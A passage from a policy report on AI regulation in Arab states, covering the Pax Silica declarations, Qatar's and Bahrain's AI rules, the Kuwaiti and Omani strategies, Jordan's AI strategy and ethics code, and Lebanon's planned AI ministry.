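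The ten San Francisco signatories are the seven founders plus Qatar, the UAE and India. The two Gulf states have therefore gone further than the members that have not signed. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites the Financial Times, says Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), which describes the position on 17 November, lists only the original ten. It is unclear whether any of the Europeans have signed since.

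### What the signatories promise

The next table compares the promises in the Lithuanian government's copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and the November text as described in the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

| | Pax Silica Declaration | Joint Statement | San Francisco Declaration |
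|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulation | No specific promise | Support for rules that favour growth and innovation | A proposed working group on "pro-innovation" policy |
| Export controls | Cooperation in enforcing each state's own policies on sensitive technology | No controls; signatories may explore joint exports of AI technology | A common description of sensitive technology and stronger enforcement of national policies |
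| Investment screening | Shared efforts on "investment security" | No screening; easier cross-border venture capital | Protection of technology and infrastructure from undue control |
| Trusted suppliers | Fewer excessive dependencies; trusted networks, cables and data centres | Trusted chips, connectivity and AI models | Diversified and trusted supply chains |
| Legally binding? | No | No | Apparently not |

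*EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed the original Declaration is a political statement without legal force. The Joint Statement uses similarly non-committal language, with signatories that "support", "aim", "plan" and "seek". Digital Policy Alert files the Declaration under "export licensing requirement", but the text does not mention export licences. According to 凤凰网, the San Francisco Declaration sets up neither a common control list nor a binding export regime.

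The most valuable sentence for the Gulf states is probably the one in the first Declaration saying that signatories "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of technology behind the AI economy. The signatories promise only to try, and a company in Doha that wants advanced American chips still needs an export licence.

Helberg said at the Hudson Institute that Washington wanted common definitions because it did not want to discover that a foreign military owned a partner's biggest port if the members were going to integrate their supply chains. The San Francisco Declaration defines sensitive technology to include goods, software and know-how that could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Its definition of critical infrastructure includes ports, communications, energy networks and digital platforms.

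Qatar promised in Pax Silica to help protect infrastructure such as ports from "undue" control, but it decides for itself what counts as undue. If a Chinese state company offered to buy part of Hamad Port, Qatar's main commercial port, Qatar could refuse the sale under its 2019 foreign investment law, which already requires government approval for foreign investors. If it approved the sale, the other signatories would have no court or arbitrator to turn to. The United States could still respond by delaying a chip licence, but that leverage would come from American export law rather than Pax Silica.

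### Does "pro-innovation" conflict with the EU AI Act?

The Joint Statement contains the group's only substantial passage on AI regulation. Its signatories support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment". They also aim to champion a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies and citizens can test, deploy and scale "secure and trusted AI ecosystems".

A government could sign this and keep almost any AI law, because the passage does not call for repealing rules or mention risk tiers, testing or approval before release. The EU AI Act also lists support for innovation among its purposes and requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes. A European official could argue that the Act's safety requirements make an AI system "secure and trusted".

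American officials and some of the press read more into the text. Helberg said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the signatories as committing to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations". The statement does not rank growth and regulation. If the signatories had agreed to put growth first, that would be hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which bans some uses regardless of how much growth they might bring.

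It is also unclear whether the EU accepted the passage. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the EU had signed the Declaration, which has no clause on AI regulation. EU membership of Pax Silica is therefore no evidence that the EU endorsed the Joint Statement.

The EU's later conduct does not suggest a change of course. The Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties in November 2025, before Pax Silica existed, although the delay took effect a month after the summit. The Act's general enforcement powers still started on 2 August 2026. Some EU governments worry that Washington's terms are too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to regulate, 凤凰网 reports. That could become a real problem if the working group on "pro-innovation" policy starts recommending particular rules, or if Washington makes access to technology depend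 on adopting them.

The United States was itself restricting AI when it presented the statement. On 25 June, the Commerce Department's ban on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models was still in force, so citizens of the partner countries could not use Fable 5. A State Department representative told The National that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". A Gulf government could reasonably conclude that "pro-innovation" describes how Washington wants its partners to treat American AI companies, while the United States keeps the right to cut off access to those companies' products.

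### Qatar's AI rules

Qatar's approach to AI was largely in place before it joined Pax Silica. The transport and communications ministry published a national AI strategy in 2019, written with the Qatar Computing Research Institute, part of a state-backed university in Doha. Its six pillars are education, data access, employment, business, research and ethics. The strategy guides public policy and places no duties on companies. In 2021 the government set up a committee to coordinate the work.

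Qatar's National Cyber Security Agency issued guidelines on the secure adoption of AI in 2024. They advise organisations on risks such as data leaks and attacks on models, and carry no penalties of their own. The agency also enforces Qatar's 2016 data protection law, which is binding.

The strictest AI rules come from the Qatar Central Bank, which issued its AI guideline in September 2024. Although it is called a guideline, it binds the banks, insurers and payment companies that the central bank licenses. They must keep a register of their AI systems, manage the risks of those systems and make senior management accountable for the results.

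Qatar's rule for finance is stricter than the EU AI Act in one respect. If a Doha bank wants to buy an American company's software for deciding on loans, and the software counts as high-risk, the bank must apply to the central bank and wait for approval. In the EU, the supplier of a credit-scoring system will usually be able to assess its own product from December 2027. A "pro-innovation" campaign against approvals before use would therefore have to target Qatar's rule.

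The American supplier could cite the Joint Statement and argue that the approval slows innovation. The central bank could reply that checking the software makes it "secure and trusted". The statement contains no procedure for settling the dispute and gives the supplier no enforceable rights, so the central bank's position would stand unless the Qatari government overruled it.

### Qatar's AI company and its partners

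Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), set up a state AI company called Qai in December 2025, days before the launch of Pax Silica. Qai and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield then announced a $20 billion joint venture for AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad.

Most of Qatar's other prominent AI partners are American. Microsoft and Google opened cloud regions in the country in 2022 and 2023. In February 2025 the government signed a five-year agreement with Scale AI, a San Francisco company, to build AI tools for public services. QIA has invested in both Anthropic and xAI. The computing institute in Doha trained one version of Fanar, its Arabic language model, from Google's open-weight Gemma 2. Qatar therefore had little Chinese AI technology to give up when it joined, unlike G42 two years earlier.

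Qatar also has resources the group needs. It normally produces about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling, and it has gas for power stations and a large fund to invest. But its gas and helium exports are at risk because they leave through the Strait of Hormuz, where the war with Iran stopped ship traffic for several weeks, according to The National.

China is one of the biggest buyers of Qatar's gas. The Chinese state companies Sinopec and CNPC have 27-year supply contracts and small stakes in Qatar's gas expansion. Energy networks that support AI supply chains count as critical infrastructure under the San Francisco Declaration, so a strict reading might put these stakes in question. There is no sign that Qatar or Washington reads the declaration that way, and Qatar would lose far more by antagonising its gas customers than it could gain from a working group.

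### What joining changed

Joining Pax Silica does not appear to have changed Qatar's AI rules so far. The strategy, the security guidelines, the data protection law and the central bank's guideline all predate January 2026. No Qatari law or regulation issued since then is known to cite the Declaration or the Joint Statement, and the central bank is not known to have dropped its approval requirement.

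Membership in Pax Silica might still have discouraged Qatar from writing a general AI act. This would be hard to detect, because governments rarely announce that they have decided not to draft a law. But Qatar had gone more than six years after its AI strategy without such an act, so Pax Silica is not needed to explain why it has none.

Pax Silica is more likely to affect decisions that the public sees less of, such as choosing telecoms suppliers, vetting data-centre customers and approving foreign investors. Qatari officials can change how they make all of these decisions without publishing a new rule. The UAE's G42 has already presented its chip-monitoring system as a blueprint for other members.

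The UAE hardly mentions regulation when explaining its motives. In the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026), minister of state Saeed Al Hajeri stresses investment, shared projects and more than 50 years of partnership with the United States. Bahrain's signature on the Joint Statement is even weaker evidence of a choice about regulation, because the text would allow almost any law, including the AI bill Bahraini legislators have considered.

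Membership in Pax Silica did not determine who got American chips. Qatar and the UAE joined in the same week, but only the UAE received the licence exemption of July 2026. Saudi Arabia has still not joined, yet the Saudi company HUMAIN won approval for American chips in November 2025.

### Chinese objections and the looseness of the pact

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the San Francisco Declaration on 16 November, calling AI the common property of humanity and objecting to ideological dividing lines and closed "small circles", 凤凰网 reported. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of "politicizing and blockading" the AI supply chain. The newspaper, which belongs to China's science ministry, argued that excluding China would raise costs and deprive the signatories' own companies of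 markets.

The Chinese criticism is right that Pax Silica's main target is China, although Helberg denies that it is a China strategy and calls it "an America strategy". The San Francisco Declaration does not name China, but its language on economic coercion, non-market practices and dependence on single suppliers fits Washington's usual complaints about Beijing. Helberg also blamed Chinese export controls for exposing how brittle supply chains are. "Blockading" is an exaggeration, since nothing in the texts obliges Qatar or the UAE to stop buying from China. Beijing has directed its criticism at the United States and Europe and does not appear to have punished either Gulf state for joining.

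A more practical objection is that the pact is too loose to align anyone. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) calls the initiative novel but asks whether it will work. The funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. The full sum would be one-eightieth the size of the Qai-Brookfield venture, so it is unlikely to influence Qatari policy.

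ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends combining a general declaration with separate bilateral agreements, arguing that this lets the United States draw on each partner's strengths. This design also explains how India, Israel, Qatar and the EU could all sign the same text, since a treaty with fixed rules on Chinese suppliers or AI regulation would probably have kept several of them out.

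The Pax Silica texts are too vague to bring national AI laws into line, but the United States can impose real conditions through its bilateral agreements. So far those conditions have concerned who may use American chips, leaving Gulf governments free to decide how to regulate AI at home. The group could become stricter. Helberg has suggested that members discuss "dependency caps", which would limit reliance on particular suppliers and tighten over time. A cap on telecoms equipment, for example, could force Emirati operators to replace Huawei hardware, which no Pax Silica text now requires them to do.

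### The Arab states outside

Of the ten Arab states and territories in the Gulf and the Levant, only Qatar and the UAE are known to be members. Bahrain had signed only the Joint Statement, and no published account of the membership mentions Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Oman, Jordan, Lebanon, Syria or the Palestinian territories. The National's list from June names only 21 of the 24 members at the time, but Gulf media would almost certainly have reported it if another Arab state had joined.

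None of these governments appears to have given a public reason for staying out. Saudi Arabia's lack of diplomatic relations with Israel, a founding member, and its use of Huawei equipment in its mobile networks are both weak explanations. Qatar has no diplomatic relations with Israel either, and it joined four months after an Israeli air strike on Doha. The UAE also uses Huawei equipment in its mobile networks.

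A better explanation may be that Saudi Arabia already gets much of what Pax Silica offers through bilateral deals. It signed its own AI partnership with Washington in November 2025. That same week, its state mining company Maaden agreed to develop a rare-earth refinery with the American producer MP Materials and the US defence department, the kind of project Pax Silica is meant to encourage. Staying out also lets Saudi Arabia avoid signing a statement that Beijing regards as hostile. Joining would bring few legal obligations, but it would make it harder for the kingdom to present itself as a partner to both the United States and China.

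## Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman

Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman have no AI company on the scale of G42 or HUMAIN, and they are mostly customers for foreign AI. Bahrain and Oman also have far less money than their neighbours. Kuwait is richer, with a sovereign wealth fund that manages about $1 trillion, but the fund invests mostly abroad, including in an AI infrastructure partnership with BlackRock, Microsoft and Abu Dhabi's MGX.

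*AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) compares the national AI strategies of all six Gulf states up to January 2025 and finds that they all rely on "soft regulation", with principles and plans instead of binding rules. Bahrain has come closest to adopting binding rules, with a bill that many websites wrongly describe as a law.

### What happened to Bahrain's AI bill

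Bahrain did not enact a standalone AI law in 2024, although *AI Regulation Bahrain*, by the testing company Nemko, refers to "Bahrain's 2024 standalone AI law". In April 2024 the Shura Council, the appointed upper house of parliament, approved a 38-article proposal from five of its members. Gulf Daily News reported that the government then had six months to draft it as legislation and refer it to Parliament. A bill becomes law in Bahrain only after both houses pass it and the king ratifies it.

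Bahrain's AI bill had not become law by the autumn of 2026. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), updated in May 2026, places the bill with the Council of Representatives, the elected lower house. The Bahraini newspaper Al Bilad (2026) still called it a bill in July, and Gulf Daily News' *AI legislation ‘must keep pace with technological changes’* (2026) described it as "under debate" on 11 October.

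Two other proposals add to the confusion. Mohammed Al Ahmed, a member of the lower house, proposed a harsher bill with prison terms of up to ten years, according to The Daily Tribune's *10-year jail term for ‘misusing’ AI*. It would set up a national AI centre under the Interior Ministry and require the regulators' approval to introduce any AI system. In November 2025 the Shura Council received a bill to add deepfakes to the cybercrime law.

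### Licences, bans and compensation

The fullest official summary of the Shura bill is in the Information and eGovernment Authority's *UNESCO’s Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Methodology Report* (2025). It cites two press articles from 2024, so the current text may differ. According to the summary, the bill would:

- require licences for developing and deploying AI, and create a unit to monitor compliance;
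- ban dangerous machines that nobody controls, full reliance on AI in life-critical decisions, and manipulative content such as deepfakes;
- entitle people to compensation from the owner or operator of an AI system that harms them;
- require the Cabinet to write a national AI strategy.

The reported maximum fines differ tenfold. The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain Shura Council approves law to curb AI abuse* gives a maximum of 2,000 dinars (about $5,300) for programming or introducing AI in a way that violates personal freedom or privacy. The same newspaper's *Bahrain lawmakers urge caution in digital playground* gives 2,000 to 20,000 dinars, and possible jail time, for manipulating images, speeches or official statements without consent. The figures are compatible if they apply to different offences, and the official summary also gives 20,000 dinars as the maximum for serious violations. Al Bilad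 adds that the authorities could issue warnings, impose rising administrative fines and withdraw licences.

Dalal Al Zayed, one of the five sponsors and chair of the Shura Council's legal committee, said that the law draws on "the European framework and the Arab model law", Gulf Daily News reported. Her statement is direct evidence of borrowing, but the summary contains little that looks European. It has no risk tiers, and its bans do not follow the list in the EU AI Act. The EU Act has no general licence for developers and no right to compensation, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Al Zayed may have been describing a newer draft, or using "European" loosely for any law that regulates AI by statute.

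### The government against the bill

The main resistance to the AI regulation bill came from Bahrain's own government. Darwish reports in *AI Regulation Bill Faces Pushback as Bahrain Eyes Practical Alternatives* that the government argued in a letter to Parliament that existing laws already cover much of what the bill would regulate. The data protection law, for instance, lets people claim compensation for mishandled data. Officials also found the drafting vague and could not tell whether "processor" meant a person, a machine or both.

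The critics' best objection is that the bill would apply only to entities based in Bahrain. If a Dubai company sold CV-ranking software to a bank in Manama, the bill might bind the bank but not the company that built the system. Bahrain imports most of its AI, so it needs a rule covering foreign providers, like the one in the EU AI Act, even more than Europe does, but the sponsors did not include one.

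The government proposed a regulatory sandbox instead. Bahrain's central bank already runs one for financial technology. The UAE has had a broader legal basis for sandboxes since 2018, when a federal law let its Cabinet license innovative projects and temporarily exempt them from other legislation, according to the Library of Congress (2024).

A sandbox would not help someone an AI system has already harmed, and the government's claim that the civil code covers such cases is only partly convincing. A patient suing over a wrong diagnosis would generally have to show who was at fault, which is hard when the hospital, software supplier and model developer can each blame the others. The bill's compensation rule would at least make clear that the owner or operator is responsible for compensation.

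Albous and his co-authors describe Gulf AI policy as a product of top-down directives. The bill partly contradicts that, because members of the Shura Council, a legislative chamber, proposed it and ministers objected. Still, the king appoints both the council and the government, and the bill has remained unfinished for more than two years.

In July 2025 Bahrain's government issued its own National Policy for the Use of Artificial Intelligence. Its four pillars are legal compliance, adoption of AI, public education, and local and international cooperation. The Information and eGovernment Authority, which wrote the policy, calls it a comprehensive framework and lists private companies among its audience. *Corporate Governance 2026*, by lawyers at a Bahraini firm (Radhi, Alali and colleagues, 2026), describes it as setting out internal government principles. The lawyers' description is the safer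 guide for a company, since a policy of this kind cannot create offences or fines.

### Oman's programme and policy

In Oman, a single ministry, the Ministry of Transport, Communications and Information Technology, handles AI policy and enforces the data protection law. Its National Programme for Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Digital Technologies, which runs from 2024 to 2026, promotes AI in the main economic sectors, aims to develop Omani technology and skills, and includes a commitment to human-centred governance. The programme assigns work to public bodies and places no duties on companies that sell AI.

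The ministry has added a general policy on the safe and ethical use of AI systems. The policy is based on the usual ethical principles and sets no penalties of its own.

Oman's most important binding rule on AI is the right to human review in its data protection law, a right it probably borrowed from the UAE. Oman's AI policy remains voluntary.

### Kuwait's strategy and its American clouds

Kuwait's AI strategy for 2025 to 2028 comes from the Central Agency for Information Technology, which runs much of the state's digital infrastructure. The strategy covers public services, skills, data and ethical rules, but it isn't binding outside government. Unlike Bahrain, where the Shura Council proposed an alternative, Kuwait has no parliament that could do so. The emir dissolved the National Assembly in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, so new laws now come by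 decree.

The strategy depends on computing power that Kuwait mostly does not own. In January 2023 Google Cloud agreed to help digitise the government and planned a cloud region in the country. In March 2025 Microsoft announced plans to build a Kuwaiti cloud region equipped for AI and to provide its Copilot assistant to government employees. Local data centres matter because the telecoms regulator generally requires more sensitive data to stay in Kuwait.

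The US CLOUD Act would still apply to the data if they were stored in Kuwait. Microsoft and Google may also need an export licence to install advanced chips there. The licence conditions would bind the cloud company, which would pass them on through its contracts. A Kuwaiti ministry could therefore have to follow American rules on who may use the chips, even though Kuwait's government, unlike the UAE's in the case of G42, had not negotiated them.

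This arrangement costs Kuwait less than building its own data centres, and the state does not have to police chips. But it leaves Kuwait with little leverage. If the US government again ordered a model switched off for foreigners, as it did in June 2026, Kuwaiti officials could only wait or change supplier.

| | Bahrain | Kuwait | Oman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main AI texts | Policy of 2025; bill before parliament | Strategy for 2025–2028 | Programme for 2024–2026; policy on safe and ethical use |
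| Binding on a private company's AI | Data protection law and other general laws | Telecoms regulator's data rules and general laws | Data protection law, with a right to human review |
| Foreign or international texts | GCC ethics manual; UNESCO's Recommendation; European and Arab models for the bill | UNESCO's Recommendation | UNESCO's Recommendation; probably UAE data law |
| Who drafted the AI texts | Information and eGovernment Authority; five Shura members for the bill | Central Agency for Information Technology | Transport, communications and IT ministry |
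| Outside help | UNESCO assessed the country's readiness | Microsoft and Google supply technology; no known drafting role | No known foreign drafter |

### The Gulf manual and the Arab League's texts

The Daily Tribune reported that Bassam Albinmohamed, the only Shura member to dissent in 2024, thought Bahrain was too small to bargain with technology providers alone. He wanted the Gulf states to act jointly, as EU members do. His argument is a good one, because a supplier might ignore a rule covering Bahrain's 1.6 million people but would find it harder to ignore one covering the whole Gulf.

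So far the GCC has produced only guidance on AI. Its ministerial committee for e-government issued a Guiding Manual on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Use, which Bahrain adopted on the same day as its national AI policy, according to the Information and eGovernment Authority's *Bahrain Launches National AI Policy and Adopts GCC Ethics Manual* (2025). The manual calls for AI to preserve human autonomy, work safely and reliably, avoid discrimination, protect privacy, and respect Islamic values and the cultural identity of Gulf societies. The GCC can also make rules that bind its members, such as their common customs law.

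The Arab League has made less progress. A working group set out in 2019 to write a unified Arab AI strategy, but the region still lacked a harmonised framework in April 2026, according to the College of Europe (2026). The League's education and culture organisation, ALECSO, has published a charter on AI ethics that combines the usual principles with an emphasis on Arab identity and language. The "Arab model law" that Al Zayed mentioned would go further, but it would bind only the states that enacted it.

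UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation is a plausible common source for these texts. Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman had all accepted it, while Albous et al. list none of them as a participant in the OECD's AI Principles or the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The Recommendation's ten principles include safety, non-discrimination, privacy and human oversight, which all have counterparts in the Gulf manual.

However, the match is too general to prove copying. "Human autonomy" is closer to the ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019, which begin with respect for human autonomy. The references to Islamic values and Gulf identity come from neither document. The manual probably draws on several international lists and adds regional values.

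UNESCO's influence on Bahrain is easier to document. The organisation and the government carried out a readiness assessment, which looks for gaps in a country's laws, skills and data. The report appeared in November 2025, four months after the national policy, so its recommendations came too late to shape that policy. They could still affect the national AI strategy, which was then in draft and due that December.

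Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman have accepted UNESCO's principles but not its argument for regulation. In her foreword to the Bahrain report, UNESCO's Lidia Brito wrote that the Recommendation is "premised on the belief that light-touch regulation" is insufficient. None of the three states has acted on that belief by passing a binding AI law. Bahrain's adoption of the Gulf manual is the clearest case of a regional text changing a state's policy, but it created no new legal duties. No binding rule in Kuwait or Oman is known to be based on the manual or on an Arab League text.

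### Selling a stroke detector

In Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman, medical device rules matter more than any AI policy for an American company whose software looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans and alerts a radiologist.

In **Bahrain**, the company would normally appoint a local representative and register the product with the National Health Regulatory Authority, submitting evidence of its quality controls and of approval in an established market, such as a European CE mark or clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In **Oman** and **Kuwait**, it would apply through a local agent, to the health ministry's drug safety centre in Oman and to the health ministry in Kuwait. Both countries give great weight to foreign approvals. None of the three appears to have a separate approval for medical AI.

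Further duties apply to the hospital's data. In Oman, whoever controls the patients' records generally needs a permit to process health data. Kuwait's storage rules might require the company to run the software on local servers. Bahrain's data protection law has its own conditions for health data.

Bahrain could become the strictest of the three if parliament passed the Shura bill. The company would then probably need an AI licence as well as its device registration. The ban on full reliance on AI in life-critical decisions should not affect software that alerts a radiologist, but it would rule out a version that started treatment by itself. Al Ahmed's bill would also require human oversight in health care and approval before use.

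For now, these health authorities rely on a foreign regulator's decision more than they copy its legal text. This makes sense because a small state could not easily hire enough specialists to repeat the FDA's work. Relying on foreign decisions could also bring in part of the EU AI Act without local legislation. From August 2028, software of this kind will have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements to be sold in Europe, and a hospital in Muscat that bought the European version would benefit from them. But a company with FDA clearance could probably enter all three markets without meeting the Act.

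A foreign approval is also weak evidence that the software works well on local patients. A model trained and tested mainly on scans from American hospitals might miss more strokes in Muscat, where the patients and scanners differ. Oman's health ministry could require a trial on a few hundred past scans from its own hospitals before registration, which would be much cheaper than building an AI regulator.

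## Jordan, Lebanon, Syria and the Palestinian territories

Jordan, Lebanon, Syria and the Palestinian territories cannot afford the tens of thousands of chips that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have negotiated with Washington to buy. Donors, trade agreements and sanctions matter more to their AI policies than access to chips on that scale. But US chip controls still apply to small orders. The US extended the controls to Jordan and Lebanon in 2023, so a university in Amman would need an export licence to buy a single server with eight Nvidia H100s.

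### Jordan's strategy and its foreign helpers

Jordan's Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship (MoDEE) writes the country's AI policy. In its first general policy document, in 2020, the ministry called for a ministerial committee, a national strategy and annual reports, according to Digital Watch's *Jordan Artificial Intelligence policy*. An ethics code followed in August 2022, and a strategy for 2023 to 2027 followed that autumn.

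*Jordan's Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Plan*, from the Ministry of Digital Economy and Entrepreneurship (MoDEE), contains 68 projects, 41 of which would apply AI in government and in sectors such as health, water and energy. Only three concern law and ethics: a review of existing legislation, a campaign to promote the ethics code, and a system for monitoring compliance with it. The targets include training 15,000 people, adding 50 AI companies and using AI in 25 government projects. None of the targets is to pass a law, and the strategy places no duties on companies.

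The ministry cites Jordanian laws and policies, domestic consultations, and "international and regional best practices" as its sources, but names no foreign model. The Government of Jordan's *The ministry of digital economy Entrepreneurship presents the draft Jordanian strategy* credits the EU and two UN bodies, ESCWA (the regional commission for Western Asia) and UNIDO (which promotes industrial development). UNIDO's *Jordan presents its AI Strategy and Implementation Roadmap* (2022) lists the same three partners at the launch.

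European help is well documented, but Jordan did not adopt European rules. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act 18 months before Jordan approved its strategy, yet the strategy has no risk tiers, list of banned practices or conformity assessments. The EU may have more influence on Jordan's later texts. It has since held a three-day workshop on AI in Jordan through TAIEX, a programme that shares European officials' expertise with other governments, according to 7enews' *Ministry of Digital Economy*.

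The strategy also shows traces of Japanese help. The governance chart in its English edition still contains a Japanese phrase that means roughly "promotion council, study subcommittee (government and academia)". A drafter in Amman is unlikely to have added it, so the chart probably came from a Japanese template. According to a MoDEE brochure, Japan's aid agency, JICA, supports the strategy with experts, training in Japan and pilot projects. In each pilot, ministry staff work with a university and a company that has won an open tender. MoDEE set out to develop four such pilots between November 2022 and January 2026. Japan's contribution seems to concern running AI projects rather than regulating them.

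### An ethics code "without coercion"

Jordan's ethics code is much more open about its origins. MoDEE's *The National Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2022) states that it follows UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation, and most of its principles, including fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, have counterparts there. It adds a chapter on the metaverse, which UNESCO's text does not cover, and is also based on the "religious values, customs and traditions of the Jordanian society".

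The code asks developers not to subject people to an AI system's decisions without a right to human intervention, and it opposes tracking people in ways that invade their privacy. But it relies on conscience, which it says will guide people "without coercion" and have more effect than laws. This is hard to reconcile with its own summary of the UNESCO Recommendation, which calls on states to take the "necessary legislative measures". Jordan adopted UNESCO's principles but deferred the legislation.

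The gap gained more practical importance when the government launched Farah, an AI spokesperson that answers the public's questions. In September 2026, Dima Tahboub, a member of parliament, asked where Farah gets its information, whether its answers represent the government's official position, and who is accountable for its mistakes, according to خبرني's *«فرح» والـ68 مشروعًا .. طهبوب تفتح ملف الذكاء الاصطناعي الحكومي* (2026). If Farah wrongly told a widow that she had no right to a pension, and she missed the deadline to apply, she could cite the code's principle of accountability, but it would give her no claim to compensation. The data protection law might not help either, because Farah could give a wrong general answer without processing any data about her.

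Tahboub also asked how many of the 68 projects the government had finished, what they had cost, and which legal framework assigns responsibility for AI errors. An opinion article on the news site Jo24 had already called the lack of legislation a gap that Jordan must close. The government has issued at least one binding instruction, but it is very narrow. A July 2026 circular forbids public bodies and state-owned companies to use AI in ways that alter flags, official seals and other national symbols, according to Ammon News' *Gov't bans use of AI in national emblems, symbols* (2026).

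### A council that coordinates

In early 2025 King Abdullah asked his prime minister, Jafar Hassan, to form and chair a National Council for Future Technology. It includes private-sector specialists and works under the guidance of Crown Prince Hussein. Ammon News' *Crown Prince at vanguard of national scheme to shape technological future* (2026) lists the council's projects, including a digital health centre and Siraj, an AI learning assistant that had reached 1.33 million users by May 2026. The Jordanian newspaper الأنباط reported that in October the crown prince told the council to start a national data initiative covering the collection, quality and responsible use of data.

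The council partly fixes a weakness MoDEE had identified in the strategy, the lack of a central AI body. MoDEE had also suggested a dedicated regulator, but the council is not one; its job is to get projects built. If Siraj gave pupils wrong answers or mishandled their data, the council would be judging a project it had promoted, as SDAIA might have to do in Saudi Arabia.

### Who pays for Jordan's AI

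The strategy directs MoDEE to seek money from "supporters and donors" and rates a lack of funds as a high risk. Donors can therefore influence which projects go ahead, and sometimes the rules that come with them. Tahboub describes a $3.5 million World Bank grant to study whether about 3,500 schools are ready for digital technology. The grant also pays for frameworks on governance, privacy and cybersecurity, so Jordanian schools could follow data rules that began in a World Bank project and never went through parliament.

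The EU has a broader relationship with Jordan. Their association agreement, in force since 2002, opened trade and provides for cooperation on bringing Jordanian law closer to the EU's in the areas it covers. It predates modern AI policy and does not oblige Jordan to copy the AI Act. In January 2025 they added a partnership with a €3 billion package for 2025 to 2027, covering the digital economy and other sectors, according to Ammon News' *Jordan-EU Conference* (2026). Only €640 million of this is in grants, and the rest is mostly loans and investment.

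At an investment conference by the Dead Sea in November 2026, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called Jordan a "smart investment" (Oweis and Mostafa, 2026, *'Strong and resilient': EU praises Jordan at conference to deepen economic ties*). On the same day, Jordan's digital economy minister, Sami Smirat, announced a package of projects in semiconductors, AI, data centres and cloud computing (الأنباط, 2026, *على هامش مؤتمر الاستثمار الأردني الأوروبي 2026 وزير الاقتصاد الرقمي يعلن عن*). European investment does not by itself bring European AI rules, since a company can build a data centre in Jordan without asking the government to change its laws.

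The AI Act is more likely to influence Jordanian companies through exports. MoDEE counted more than 75 AI companies in Jordan when it wrote the strategy. If one of them sold exam-scoring software to a school in Greece, it would have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements from December 2027. It might then sell the same version in Amman to avoid maintaining two products. A company that sold only to Jordanian and Gulf customers would not have this reason to follow the Act.

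The United States gives Jordan more money than the EU does, but AI is a minor part of the relationship. A 2022 memorandum set American aid at $1.45 billion a year from 2023 to 2029, mostly for the budget and the military. The two countries have also had a free trade agreement since 2001. These ties give Jordan good reason not to antagonise Washington over chips or Chinese suppliers, even without an AI agreement. American companies also have influence. OpenAI included Jordan in the first group of its Education for Countries programme in January 2026, so its products may shape how Jordanian schools use AI before the government writes detailed rules for them.

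Relying on donors is risky. The United States froze most foreign aid in January 2025 and closed its aid agency, USAID, that July. A Jordanian ministry that builds an AI service with a three-year grant still has to pay for staff, updates and computing in the fourth year. Tahboub's questions about costs and results therefore also concern which of the 68 projects can continue without outside money.

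### Lebanon's ministry in waiting

On 9 September 2025, Lebanon's Cabinet approved a bill to create a Ministry of Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence (L'Orient Today, *The formation of Lebanon’s new AI ministry has the tech community divided*). The bill also needs parliament's approval, which was still pending when Kamal Shehadi, the minister of state for technology and AI, spoke to L'Orient Today for *Lebanon’s AI Ministry*, though some articles treat the ministry as already created. Shehadi has held the technology post since February 2025 and is also minister for people displaced by Lebanon's wars. Nasrallah (2025) reported in *Artificial Intelligence, real obstacles* that the technology post came without a clear mandate.

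The new ministry would write a national strategy for technology and AI and connect the government with the private sector, according to the bank Credit Libanais. Without waiting for parliament, Shehadi presented a strategy for digital transformation and AI in October 2025 that stresses skills, digital infrastructure and support for start-ups (NNA, *Minister of State for Technology and Artificial Intelligence, Kamal Shehadeh presents National*, 2025). He also discussed a National Digitization Authority. Two members of parliament, César Abi Khalil and Nicolas Sehnaoui, had proposed a separate National Authority for Artificial Intelligence in June.

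Lebanon could therefore end up with a ministry and two authorities whose work overlaps. A hospital that wanted to use an AI system to rank patients for surgery might have to ask all three, as well as the health ministry, whether it could. The proposals would create institutions, but they do not yet amount to a choice among European, American and Chinese rules. Lebanon's 2018 data protection law, which follows an older French approach, is closer to a European model than anything in the known AI plans.

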